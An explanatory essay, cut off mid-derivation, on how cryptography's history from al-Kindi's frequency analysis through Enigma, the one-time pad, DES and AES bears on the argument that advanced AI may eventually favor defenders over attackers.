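# Modern cryptography as a precedent for maturing technology favoring defenders

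## What does it mean to say that cryptography came to favor defenders?

Cryptography uses mathematical methods to keep information secret and to show who produced it. Cryptanalysis is the study of breaking those methods without the key. For centuries, skilled codebreakers could read most of the secret writing they obtained. By the early 21st century, anyone could download free software whose encryption no government had publicly shown it could break directly. Some writers treat this reversal as a precedent. They reason that if one technology came to favor defenders as it matured, others may too, possibly including advanced AI.

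### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher is a procedure that turns a readable message, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which should look random to anyone who intercepts it. A key is the secret value that controls the procedure. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) uses the shift cipher as its example. The sender replaces each letter with the one N places later in the alphabet, so if N is 2, A becomes C and B becomes D. N is the key, and a recipient who knows it can recover the message by shifting each letter back N places. An eavesdropper who knows only that the sender used a shift cipher has at most 25 values to try, which takes a few minutes with a pencil. Modern ciphers also use a secret key to control a procedure, but the procedure is far more complicated and there are vastly more possible keys.

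A shift cipher is a simple case of symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the message. Two people have to agree on a key before they can talk privately, and for a long time that meant meeting in person or trusting a courier. In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, which avoids this problem. Each person has two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Two strangers can therefore agree on a secret key even if other people are listening, as a web browser and a bank's server do whenever a customer logs in. This is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time.

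The same pair of keys can produce a digital signature. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from the message (in practice from a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash), and anyone with the public key can check that value. If the check succeeds, the reader knows that nobody has altered the message and that it came from the holder of the private key. An attacker who breaks a signature method can forge signatures, for instance to pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

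"Attacker" and "defender" describe roles, regardless of who is in the right. The defender wants to keep a message secret or prevent a signature from being forged, and the attacker wants to read the message or forge the signature without the key. A detective with a warrant to tap a drug dealer's phone is an attacker, and the dealer is a defender. Most governments play both roles. A world that favors defenders is therefore not necessarily safer, though banks, hospitals and dissidents have good reason to prefer it.

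### Three measures of the balance

The offense-defense balance, an idea from the study of war, compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a standard illustration in which a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a neighbor that has invested $1 million in defense, making the balance 3:1.

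They add that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. An essay titled *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives an example with invented countries. To seize half of a mountainous neighbor, an invader might have to spend three times as much as the defender. To seize all of it, the invader might have to spend only as much as the defender, because the neighbor's small population cannot hold the whole territory. The balance changes with the objective even though the terrain is the same. The claim that cryptography favors defenders needs the same kind of specification, and people who make it tend to switch between three different measures.

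The narrowest sense compares the effort needed to break an algorithm with the effort needed to use it. By this measure, modern cryptography looks overwhelmingly good for the defender. A phone encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, while deriving a private key from its public key would take longer than the age of the universe, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, unless quantum computers make it feasible. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, objects to cost ratios in general because an assessment must also count what an operation is worth to each side. An attacker will spend three times what the defender spent if the target is worth ten times what the attack costs. The objection has little force against a sound cipher, since no target justifies a computation that nobody can finish, but it matters a good deal once the attacker finds an easier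 way in.

Scaling is a different matter: how the cost ratio moves as both sides grow stronger. The 3:1 illustration quietly assumes that the ratio stays put, so that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million just offsets $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop the assumption. They take the defender's investment, D, and divide it by the smallest attacking investment, A, that would bring the attacker a chosen level of expected success:

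R(D) = D / (smallest sufficient A)

They put the defender in the numerator, so a larger R means an easier attack, and a 3:1 balance in the older notation becomes R = 1/3. Then they ask what happens to R as D rises. Their simplest case is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little because the invader walks around it, but building the other half much more than doubles the wall's value. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, extra investment on both sides first helps the attacker, who uses it to find gaps, and later helps the defender, when few gaps are left to find.

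In his June 2026 reflection *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier explains that making a cipher's key slightly longer adds almost no work for the defender but multiplies the attacker's work. If that holds, the defender's lead grows as both sides get faster computers.

The last measure is outcome, meaning who ends up with the data. An attacker who wants a message doesn't have to break the cipher, but can instead break into the sender's computer and copy the text before the software encrypts it, or into the recipient's and copy it after the software decrypts it.

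Encryption can take far more effort to break than to use, and attackers can still get the data. The files that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, show that it failed to break some encryption but still obtained a great deal of data. Schneier (2013), in *The NSA Is Breaking Most Encryption on the Internet*, wrote after seeing many of the documents that the agency could decrypt most of the internet, and that it did so "primarily by cheating, not by mathematics." Yet NSA's *Intercept with OTR encrypted chat* (2014), a record from the same files, shows a 2012 chat that the agency had captured and could not decrypt. The participants had used Off-the-Record, a free chat encryption protocol. The digital-rights group EFF concluded from documents published by *Der Spiegel* that the agency's efforts against PGP, a long-established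 program for encrypting email, appeared to have failed, but that virtual private networks were much more exploitable than many people who relied on them for privacy had thought.

### The claim and the people who make it

The claim about cryptography and AI combines history with a prediction, and a reader can accept the history but reject the prediction.

The historical half of the claim is that lone experts once broke most ciphers, whereas free encryption software now withstands attacks by states. American wiretap records show the recent part of this change. According to *Warranted Wiretapping*, from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, officials were still decrypting the messages in every wiretap where they reported encryption in 2010. They failed in 4 of 13 such wiretaps in 2015 and in 383 of 398 in 2020. The official U.S. Courts report for 2025 lists failures in 217 of 229 encrypted state wiretaps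 and 269 of 296 federal ones, or about 93 percent overall.

These numbers cover only messages intercepted in transit, and police who later seize and unlock a suspect's phone may read the same messages there. The U.S. Courts also reported that judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, so officials encountered encryption in only about three in ten. The numbers also describe police forces rather than intelligence agencies. There is less public evidence of what a state can do with its full resources. It consists of a few leaked files, now more than a decade old, about organizations with every reason to hide a success. The historical half of the claim is therefore a statement about what is publicly known. It came into question in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption, as ABC News'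 *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported.

The predictive half of the claim is that advanced AI will also end up favoring defenders. That means reaching a lasting state in which further progress by both sides does not restore attackers' earlier success. Defenders can hold a lead for a decade and then lose it, so even thirty years of successful defense is evidence of such a state but does not establish it.

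Much of the argument goes back to a blog post, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023), which argued that technological revolutions have left the balance roughly unchanged. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet cyberattacks neither disappeared nor became overwhelming. War deaths per capita varied widely from 1400 to 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. On this view, anyone who expects AI to be different bears a heavy burden of proof. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agreed at least that the question is key to deciding how pessimistic to be about humanity's chances of defending itself against a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

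A commenter under Tabarrok's post offered encryption as a counterexample. The commenter wrote that a couple of centuries before the Second World War, a single hired expert had a decent chance of reading someone's secret correspondence. During the war, the same job took elite teams, and their success was in real doubt. Now a private individual can download a program and be fairly confident that nobody can break its encryption, although other mistakes may still give them away.

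The same commenter also criticized Tabarrok's measure, arguing that people would never have moved so much of the economy online if they could not mostly defend it there. If attackers had kept the advantage, the internet would be smaller and poorer, but the share of it lost to criminals might be about the same. This seems right, and the outcome measure has the same problem, because people adjust what they expose to what they think they can protect.

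Another commenter under the post suggested that encryption may be an instance of a general pattern in information technology, in which the defender gains whenever both sides have equally advanced tools. On this view, AI should also increasingly favor defenders, provided that enough people have access to it. The prediction depends heavily on that condition, because the pattern doesn't cover cases where an attacker gets the better model first.

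The boldest version comes from a separate online discussion about what a language model might be able to do in 2030. One participant expected gains in intelligence to put defense far ahead in computer security, and compared hackers to pirates, once a serious menace and now a minor one. The same participant expected the contest between cryptography and cryptanalysis to end in a decisive victory for defense. Another participant reasoned that a defender can in principle reach a final state, a system with no holes left, while an attacker has no such state to reach. A skeptic accepted this but replied that it does not determine who gains in the years before anyone reaches that state.

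None of these short comments works out the argument. Writers who have published on the subject at more length make weaker claims for defenders. In an older essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier called AI the most promising technology he had seen for "bringing defense up to par with offense", which means parity rather than an advantage. By June 2026 he thought it unclear who would win the race between AI-written exploits and AI-written patches. OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an August 2026 letter wrote of a "defenders' window", which implies that the advantage could be temporary (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

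Other people treat an advantage for defense as a goal to work toward. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* cites Vitalik Buterin, whose "defensive acceleration" agenda would speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks new technology could conceivably shift the balance in biology toward defense. The essay cautions against this enthusiasm, arguing that technologies have no built-in balance and that strategy and politics largely determine how an invention affects the risk of conflict.

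### What the claim would mean for a pause

Whether AI will eventually favor defenders bears directly on proposals to slow or halt its development. Such proposals are under active discussion, and in August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* discussed an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. If AI follows the course that Garfinkel and Dafoe found in their models, technical progress will help attackers more at first and defenders more later. A pause that begins during the early, offense-favored period could prolong it, because attackers would keep tools good enough to find gaps while defenders waited for tools good enough to close them. This argument against a pause holds only if the world can get through the offense-favored period, since a large enough swing toward offense could do irreversible harm even if later progress would have favored defenders.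 It also assumes that defense does not improve during a pause. If developers stopped building stronger models while everyone else used existing ones to keep repairing software and replacing old equipment, the pause would shorten the offense-favored period.

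## Why were hand and machine ciphers routinely broken?

Around 1590, Henry IV of France intercepted enciphered letters to the Spanish government from members of the Catholic League, who were fighting to keep him off the throne. The mathematician François Viète found the key for him, and for nearly two years the king could follow his enemies' plans. Auguste Kerckhoffs recounts this in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), a survey of secret writing for the French army. Codes and ciphers were not much more secure by his own day. During the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, a military attaché's coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer read it within a few hours.

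Both men were talented, but the ciphers were far easier to break than the number of possible keys suggests. From the Middle Ages to the Second World War, successful codebreakers found one piece of the key, checked it against the message, and went on to the next, so they rarely had to guess a whole key at once.

### Counting letters

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, the same way throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements. A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on, which gives about 4 × 10^26 (or 2^88) possible keys. The Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one.

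In ninth-century Baghdad, the scholar al-Kindi described a method, now called frequency analysis, that makes this search unnecessary. The codebreaker counts how often each letter occurs in ordinary writing in the same language and how often each symbol occurs in the secret message, then matches the two lists. The method works because substitution replaces the letters but preserves the statistics of the language. If E makes up about 12.7 percent of English text, the symbol that replaces it makes up about the same share of the ciphertext, and the symbol for Q is still followed by the symbol for U.

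Suppose the intercepted message has 200 letters. E should turn up about 25 times and T about 18, while J, Q, X and Z hardly appear. In so short a sample, letters with similar frequencies often change places in the ranking, so the codebreaker can't simply read off the key. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), therefore assumed only that the count sorts the alphabet into four frequency groups, of 2, 9, 9 and 6 letters. The number of keys that fit such a sorting is

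2! × 9! × 9! × 6! ≈ 1.9 × 10^14

In one case, counting how often each letter appeared in 200 letters of ciphertext eliminated all but one in every two trillion keys. Codebreakers can then use common letter pairs, doubled letters and guessed words to find the right key among those left.

Shannon called the possibility of solving for a key bit by bit "the crucial weakness of most ciphering systems." If each test rules out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests are enough to find one key among 2^88. He compared this to finding one light coin among 27 with three weighings of a balance. Narrowing down the keys this way takes work in proportion to the length of the key, rather than to the number of keys, as trying complete keys one by one does.

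He also worked out how much text a codebreaker needs before only one sensible reading remains, a length he called the unicity distance. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits of information. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5, and the other 3.2 bits are redundancy. Each intercepted letter therefore removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key, which starts at 88.4 bits:

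88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6

Pommerening calculates in *Theoretical Security* that about 28 letters of English are enough to determine the key. Shannon's curve, based on an older estimate of redundancy, gave about 27 letters, and he reported that trials placed the point between 20 and 30. Several different messages fit a shorter ciphertext equally well, but a longer one normally has only one solution. Finding it may still take a lot of work, which more text makes easier.

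### The Vigenère cipher

Changing the substitution throughout a message makes letter counts less useful. The Vigenère cipher, a sixteenth-century method, does this with a keyword. Each keyword letter stands for a shift along the alphabet (A for 0, B for 1, C for 2), and the sender repeats the keyword for the length of the message. With the keyword CID, the first letter moves 2 places, the second 8, the third 3, and the fourth 2 again. E can now be encrypted as three different letters, so a count over the whole message reveals very little.

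The method and its relatives had a reputation for being very hard to break. Voltaire wrote that people who boasted of deciphering a letter without knowing what it was about were greater charlatans than those who claimed to understand a language they had never learned. Lewis Carroll published a version in 1868 and called it unbreakable. By then Charles Babbage, the English computing pioneer, had privately found an attack, and Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, had published one in 1863.

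The attack exploits the repetition of the keyword. Kerckhoffs, who considered Kasiski's procedure needlessly complicated, gave a simpler version and tried it on this message, which has 36 letters:

RMU UWQ PMQ GXH WBG GKK KNI TMU XWW TMG GXH EPH

He began by looking for repeated groups. GXH and MU each recur after 21 letters, GG after 15 and TM after 6. Such repeats usually arise when the same part of the keyword enciphers the same plaintext, so the distance between them should be a multiple of the keyword's length. The common factor of 21, 15 and 6 is 3.

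The first, fourth, seventh and every third letter after that must then have the same shift, so al-Kindi's method works on each set of letters separately. The most common letter is G in the first set, M in the second and H in the third. The message is in French, where E is the most common letter, so the shifts are 2 (E to G), 8 (E to M) and 3 (E to H). These correspond to the key letters C, I and D. The deciphered message is *Personne ne peut déchiffrer votre dépêche*, which means "Nobody can decipher your dispatch."

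A longer keyword helps the defender far less than the number of keys would suggest, which matters for scaling, the second measure in the previous section. Each extra letter multiplies the number of keys by 26 but gives the codebreaker only one more set of letters to count. The extra length does help, because it makes each set shorter and repeats rarer, and Kerckhoffs admitted that messages with no repeats at all were difficult.

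### Keeping only the key secret

Kerckhoffs is better known today for the six requirements he set for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. By "the system" he meant everything except the key, including the tables, codebooks and devices. He reasoned that an army that gives its cipher equipment to many officers can lose a copy in any engagement. It can replace a key far more easily than a whole system, provided the correspondents can change the key at will, which is his third requirement.

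Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy already has their design, though they need not publish it. Shannon adopted the same assumption and called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic."

Some officers of the period thought Kerckhoffs was asking too much. They argued that orders in the field go out of date within three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive much longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. More importantly, once the enemy has recovered a key from one message, he can instantly read every other message that uses it. He may therefore need to break only one message, even though the defender has to encipher each one.

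### Enigma

The Enigma machine, which the German armed forces used before and during the Second World War, automatically changed its substitution with each letter. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three wired wheels called rotors. A fixed part called the reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard to light up a letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, which changed the current's path. The sequence of substitutions repeated only after about 17,000 letters, far longer than any message, so Kasiski's attack did not work.

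From late 1938, an army Enigma operator chose three rotors from a set of five and put them in order, which allowed 60 arrangements. The rotors had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and a plugboard with ten cables could be wired in about 1.5 × 10^14 ways. Together, these settings gave about 1.6 × 10^20 keys, or about 2^67. The positions of the rings on the rotors multiplied this total by at most a few hundred. Even then, Enigma had thousands of times fewer keys than the simple substitution cipher that al-Kindi could break by counting letters. Enigma was still far harder to break, so the number of keys is a poor measure of a cipher's security.

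About 47 of the 67 bits came from the plugboard, and the Poles were the first codebreakers to avoid searching through them. In late 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the rotors with the help of key lists from a French spy. He then attacked the daily settings by exploiting a German operating habit. All operators on a network set their rotors to the same position for the day, chose three letters as the starting position for their own message, and typed those three letters twice in case of radio errors. The first and fourth letters of every message were therefore encryptions of the same letter, as were the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

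With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could link these letters into chains. If one message had A first and D fourth, and another had D first and K fourth, the chain ran from A to D to K, and eventually back to A. The plugboard affected which letters appeared in a chain but not its length. The lengths depended only on the order and positions of the three rotors, which had just 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 possible settings. Rejewski's team had catalogued them on cards by about 1936. After that, they could find the day's rotor setting largely by looking it up.

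The Germans changed the procedure in September 1938. In December they added two rotors, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60 and overwhelmed the small Polish bureau. In July 1939 the Poles gave their methods to Britain and France. In 1940 the Germans stopped typing the message setting twice, but by then Alan Turing had designed the British bombe, a machine that did not depend on that habit. Gordon Welchman, a fellow codebreaker, soon made it much more powerful.

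The bombe depended on cribs, which were guesses at part of the plaintext. Many came from routine weather reports and stock phrases. Others came from operators who sent the same message in Enigma and in a weaker cipher that the British could already read. Enigma's reflector allowed the same setting to encrypt and decrypt, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker could therefore slide a crib along the ciphertext and reject any position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext. For a crib of 20 letters, this eliminates a wrong position slightly more than half the time.

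For each rotor setting, the bombe assumed that the plugboard paired one letter with another and followed the consequences through the crib. A contradiction ruled out every plugboard wiring that included the assumed pair. The bombe therefore had to run through about a million rotor settings (60 × 17,576) instead of 10^20 complete keys. The reflector was a design flaw, but most of the other weaknesses came from how people used the machine. If good procedures had been strictly enforced, the Allies could not have broken the plugboard Enigma with the means they had at the time.

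### Shannon's theory and the one-time pad

One cipher of the period, the one-time pad, had no such openings when people used it correctly. It works like a Vigenère cipher whose keyword is random, as long as the message, and never reused. According to Light Blue Touchpaper (2018), a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, it grew out of the cable industry in the United States. Gilbert Vernam combined messages with a key on paper tape, and Joseph Mauborgne suggested using each tape only once. The name comes from the sheets of random digits that spies and diplomats used instead of tape.

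Shannon proved that a cipher can achieve perfect secrecy, which he defined as the condition that seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability an enemy should assign to any possible message. Interception then teaches the enemy nothing about the contents, however much time and computing power he has. Shannon's 1949 paper grew out of a classified 1945 report, which Diffie (2015) considers the root of his theory of communication as well.

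The proof for the one-time pad is short. Write M for the message, K for the key and E for the ciphertext, where E is M plus K, letter by letter, going back to A after Z. For any M and any E of the same length, exactly one K turns the first into the second. If there are n keys and all are equally likely, the probability of seeing E is 1/n whatever the message was. Bayes' theorem gives

P(M given E) = P(M) × P(E given M) / P(E) = P(M) × (1/n) / (1/n) = P(M)

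An enemy who intercepts QMVXGB can test every key. The key QTCXER turns it into ATTACK, ZICPPX turns it into RETIRE, and every other six-letter string results from some other key. The ciphertext gives no evidence for one string over another, so the enemy cannot confirm a partial guess.

Every cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Every message must be able to produce any given ciphertext, and each must do so with a different key, or the recipient couldn't tell which message was sent. In general, the key must therefore be as long as everything the users will ever send. Somebody has to generate it, deliver it safely beforehand, guard it and destroy it. A hundred embassies that all want to write to one another need separate pads for 4,950 pairs. Shannon thought perfect systems suitable for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or for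 cases with very few possible messages.

For everyone else, Shannon proposed a different standard, which he called practical secrecy. A cipher with a short key has only one solution once the enemy has enough text, so the designer should make that solution as laborious as possible to find. Shannon suggested two ways to defeat statistical attacks. Diffusion spreads the patterns of the language over long stretches of ciphertext, so they no longer show up in counts of single letters or pairs. Confusion makes the relationship between ciphertext and key so complex that the codebreaker can't work out one part of the key without the rest. It is meant to prevent the piecemeal key recovery that broke simple substitution and the Vigenère cipher. Designers of modern symmetric ciphers still aim for both.

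### What happened when the Soviets reused their pads

Shannon's proof assumes that nobody uses a pad twice. Soviet intelligence officers in the 1940s converted their messages into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from a one-time pad. American cable companies had collected copies of the traffic since 1939, but the US Army made no serious effort to read it before February 1943 because it believed the system unbreakable. The organization that made pads for the KGB, the Soviet security service, had produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an official NSA history.

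If two messages share a page, subtracting one ciphertext from the other gives

(M1 + K) − (M2 + K) = M1 − M2

Subtracting one message from another encrypted with the same pad page removes the key and leaves the difference between two meaningful messages, which has patterns that a codebreaker can exploit. The Soviets had sent the duplicate pages to widely separated offices, so the Americans first had to discover which messages shared a page. In October 1943 a team under Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs of reuse. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein realized that the messages included some groups from the pad in the clear, and that two messages with the same group in the right place shared a page.

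Removing the pad left the messages still in code, so Meredith Gardner and other linguists had to reconstruct the codebook. Gardner read the first message in February 1946, and the work went on until 1980. The decrypts exposed Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, and identified more than 200 people with links to Soviet intelligence.

Historians disagree about why the Russians used pages twice. The Cryptologic Almanac attributes it to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) calls that explanation probable but says the reason is unknown. Light Blue Touchpaper says the Russians presumably thought using a page twice was safe enough. They were nearly right, since analysts had believed that two messages on one page were too few to exploit and had to invent new statistical methods to do so. Even then, the analysts read only about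 3,000 of many thousands of messages, and many of those only in part.

### Unbroken systems and what most defenders lacked

Codebreakers did not always win. Most Venona traffic is still unread, and no one is publicly known to have broken SIGABA, the main American rotor machine of the Second World War, while it was in service. When German submarines adopted a four-rotor Enigma in February 1942, the British lost the ability to read their messages for about ten months. Amateurs can get lucky too. A cipher that the Zodiac killer mailed to a San Francisco newspaper in 1969 went unsolved until December 2020, when three codebreakers in three countries broke it with the help of computers. The historical record also makes codebreakers look more successful than they were, because broken messages make better stories than unread ones, which usually end up in archives. Strong secrecy existed before 1945,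 but it was expensive, and a few governments had most of it.

Other defenders lacked a theory of attack. They judged a cipher by how many keys it had or by whether it resisted the attacks they knew. Shannon observed that many systems designed to resist every known attack had later led codebreakers to develop new ones that broke them. Without concepts such as redundancy and unicity distance, a designer could not easily tell whether an added complication made the cipher harder to break or just looked impressive.

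Public testing might have compensated for some of this, but people who could break ciphers had reasons to keep quiet. Babbage did not publish his attack, and governments that employed codebreakers wanted their targets to keep trusting their ciphers. Kerckhoffs complained that French experts were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, which he blamed partly on the absence of any serious published work on codebreaking. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe read his article as an early defense of publishing attacks, since he thought officers would avoid blunders only once they had learned to break ciphers themselves. Open competitions between cipher designs did not begin until about a century later.

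Even a designer who had read Shannon would have struggled to apply his advice by hand. Kerckhoffs's last three requirements were that a cipher work over the telegraph, that one person be able to carry and operate it, and that it demand neither mental strain nor a long list of rules. Shannon's aims conflict with these requirements. If every letter of ciphertext depends on much of the key and on many letters of the message, a clerk must do a great deal of arithmetic, and one slip can garble a whole passage for the recipient. Rotor machines took over some of that labor, but they could do only what their wiring allowed. Electronic computers later made it easy to mix the message and the key thoroughly, many times over, without a mistake.

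## Why does a longer key burden the attacker far more than the defender?

Most modern symmetric ciphers repeat a few simple operations many times, using different key material each time. The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, which the US standards agency NIST selected in 2000 after a public contest. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies three versions, AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, named for their key lengths in bits.

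### How AES scrambles a message

AES works on blocks of 128 bits, or 16 bytes, which it arranges in a grid of four rows and four columns. A byte is eight bits and can take 256 values. Each repetition, called a round, changes the grid in four steps:

1. Substitute bytes: a fixed table called an S-box gives a replacement for each byte.
2. Shift rows: the second row moves one place to the left, the third two places and the fourth three. Bytes that drop off the left end come back on the right.
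3. Mix columns: a fixed formula replaces each byte with a combination of all four bytes in its column.
4. Add the round key: the computer compares the grid, bit by bit, with 128 bits of key material. It writes 0 where the two bits match and 1 where they differ, an operation called XOR.

Everything here is public except the key. A separate routine expands the key into round keys, one used before the first round and one for each round. AES-128 has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12 and AES-256 has 14, and in all three the last round skips the column mixing. The recipient, who has the same key, can compute the same round keys and undo the steps in reverse order.

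Two rounds are enough to spread a small change throughout the block, which is the diffusion that Shannon recommended. If one byte of the message changes, the first column mixing spreads the change to all four bytes of a column. The next row shift moves those bytes into four different columns, and the next column mixing spreads the change to all 16 bytes.

The S-box supplies the confusion. The other three steps are linear, so every output bit is the XOR of certain input and key bits. With those steps alone, a codebreaker who knew a little plaintext could write the cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them almost instantly. The S-box prevents this because no linear formula closely approximates its output.

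Unlike a simple substitution cipher, AES gives a codebreaker no easy way to confirm a guess at part of the key. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts the message into the same kind of gibberish as a random key does, so the obvious method is to test whole keys.

### The cost of searching every key

Suppose an attacker knows one block of plaintext, perhaps the standard opening of a file, and has the matching ciphertext. They can encrypt the plaintext with one key after another until the result matches, then test that key on another block to rule out a coincidence. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and on average the attacker has to try half of them, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

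Here is how long it would take to try every key at 10^18 guesses a second:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^13 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years |

The 128-bit search would take nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 multiplies the attacker's search by 2^128, but it requires only 16 more bytes of key from the user and four more rounds, which add about 40 percent more computation per block.

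This is why Schneier wrote in June 2026 that cryptography's mathematical properties "greatly favor the defender". He contrasted cryptography with software security, which he considers an arms race.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, the defender's investment D grows roughly in proportion to the key length n, in bits, while the smallest sufficient attack A grows as 2^n. Their ratio R = D/A therefore approaches zero as keys get longer. Going from 128 to 129 bits raises D by less than one percent and cuts R almost in half.

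Faster computers give the attacker little help against longer keys. Each doubling of speed lets the attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time, so an attacker who can search 56-bit keys today needs 72 doublings to search 128-bit keys equally fast. At one doubling every two years, that would take 144 years. The defender's computers would also get faster in that time, making longer keys easier to use.

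### The rise and fall of DES

The US government's previous standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had too short a key. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public to propose a cipher for sensitive but unclassified data. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) explains that the NSA was reluctant to design one itself, because people who learned to attack it might learn to attack the agency's other systems. IBM submitted a design, which became DES in 1977. It encrypts 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds with a 56-bit key.

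IBM originally planned a 64-bit key. IBM said its engineers needed eight of the bits for error checking, but according to persistent rumors, the NSA had pressed for a shorter key. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits and compromised with IBM on 56.

Whitfield Diffie had suspected something like this before the design was public. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't break, but would be embarrassed to endorse an obviously weak one. In his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he recalls first estimating that a $650 million machine could find a DES key in a week. He and Martin Hellman later lowered the estimate to $20 million and one day. They imagined a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, which could try all 2^56 keys in 20 hours.

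The government held a workshop on the question in August 1976. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) concluded that a machine that could try every key in a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. The Bureau's encryption hardware would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. The two sides roughly agreed on the price of a purpose-built machine and disagreed mainly about how soon anyone could build one.

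The price of finding a DES key kept falling. In *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993), Michael Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet won a public DES-breaking contest in 1997 after five months, and another in early 1998 after 39 days.

US officials were still saying that breaking a single DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. To refute them, EFF built a machine in less than a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it decrypted a contest message that read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours.

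By luck, the machine found the right key after about a quarter of the search. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) put the average at 4.5 days, which was still short enough to settle the argument over DES. Diffie thought the machine mattered more than the internet contests, because a spy can run a machine in a locked room but cannot ask thousands of strangers to help decrypt a stolen message. Switching to a longer key does not protect messages already sent with DES, which he pointed out were now vulnerable if anyone had kept a copy.

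DES failed because its key was too short. "Faster, cheaper chips" broke it, Landau says, although mathematicians had also found clever attacks by then. The remedy was a longer key. Searching 128-bit keys in the time EFF took to search 56-bit ones would require 2^72 of its machines, or about 5 × 10^21.

Extra key bits help only if the cipher uses them well, though. Encrypting twice with DES, with two different keys, gives 112 bits of key but hardly any more security against an attacker with enough storage. The attacker encrypts a known plaintext with every possible first key and stores the results, then decrypts the ciphertext with every possible second key and looks for a match. This takes about 2 × 2^56 steps instead of 2^112. Encrypting three times with three keys does help, because the attacker must then try every combination of two keys on one side of the match. Wiener recommended triple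 encryption in 1993, and many DES users adopted it while they waited for AES.

### Looking for something better than search

The exponential gap exists only if no attack is much better than trying every key. The Vigenère cipher fails this condition badly because a codebreaker can find the keyword one letter at a time. Nobody has proved that AES meets the condition, but cryptanalysts have looked for a shortcut for more than 25 years, and their published results would help an attacker very little.

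One of the most important methods they have tried is differential cryptanalysis. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, describe it as a study of how the difference between two related plaintexts changes during encryption. A codebreaker who tries to follow a single message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Following the difference between two messages, a and b, gets rid of the key bits k:

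(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

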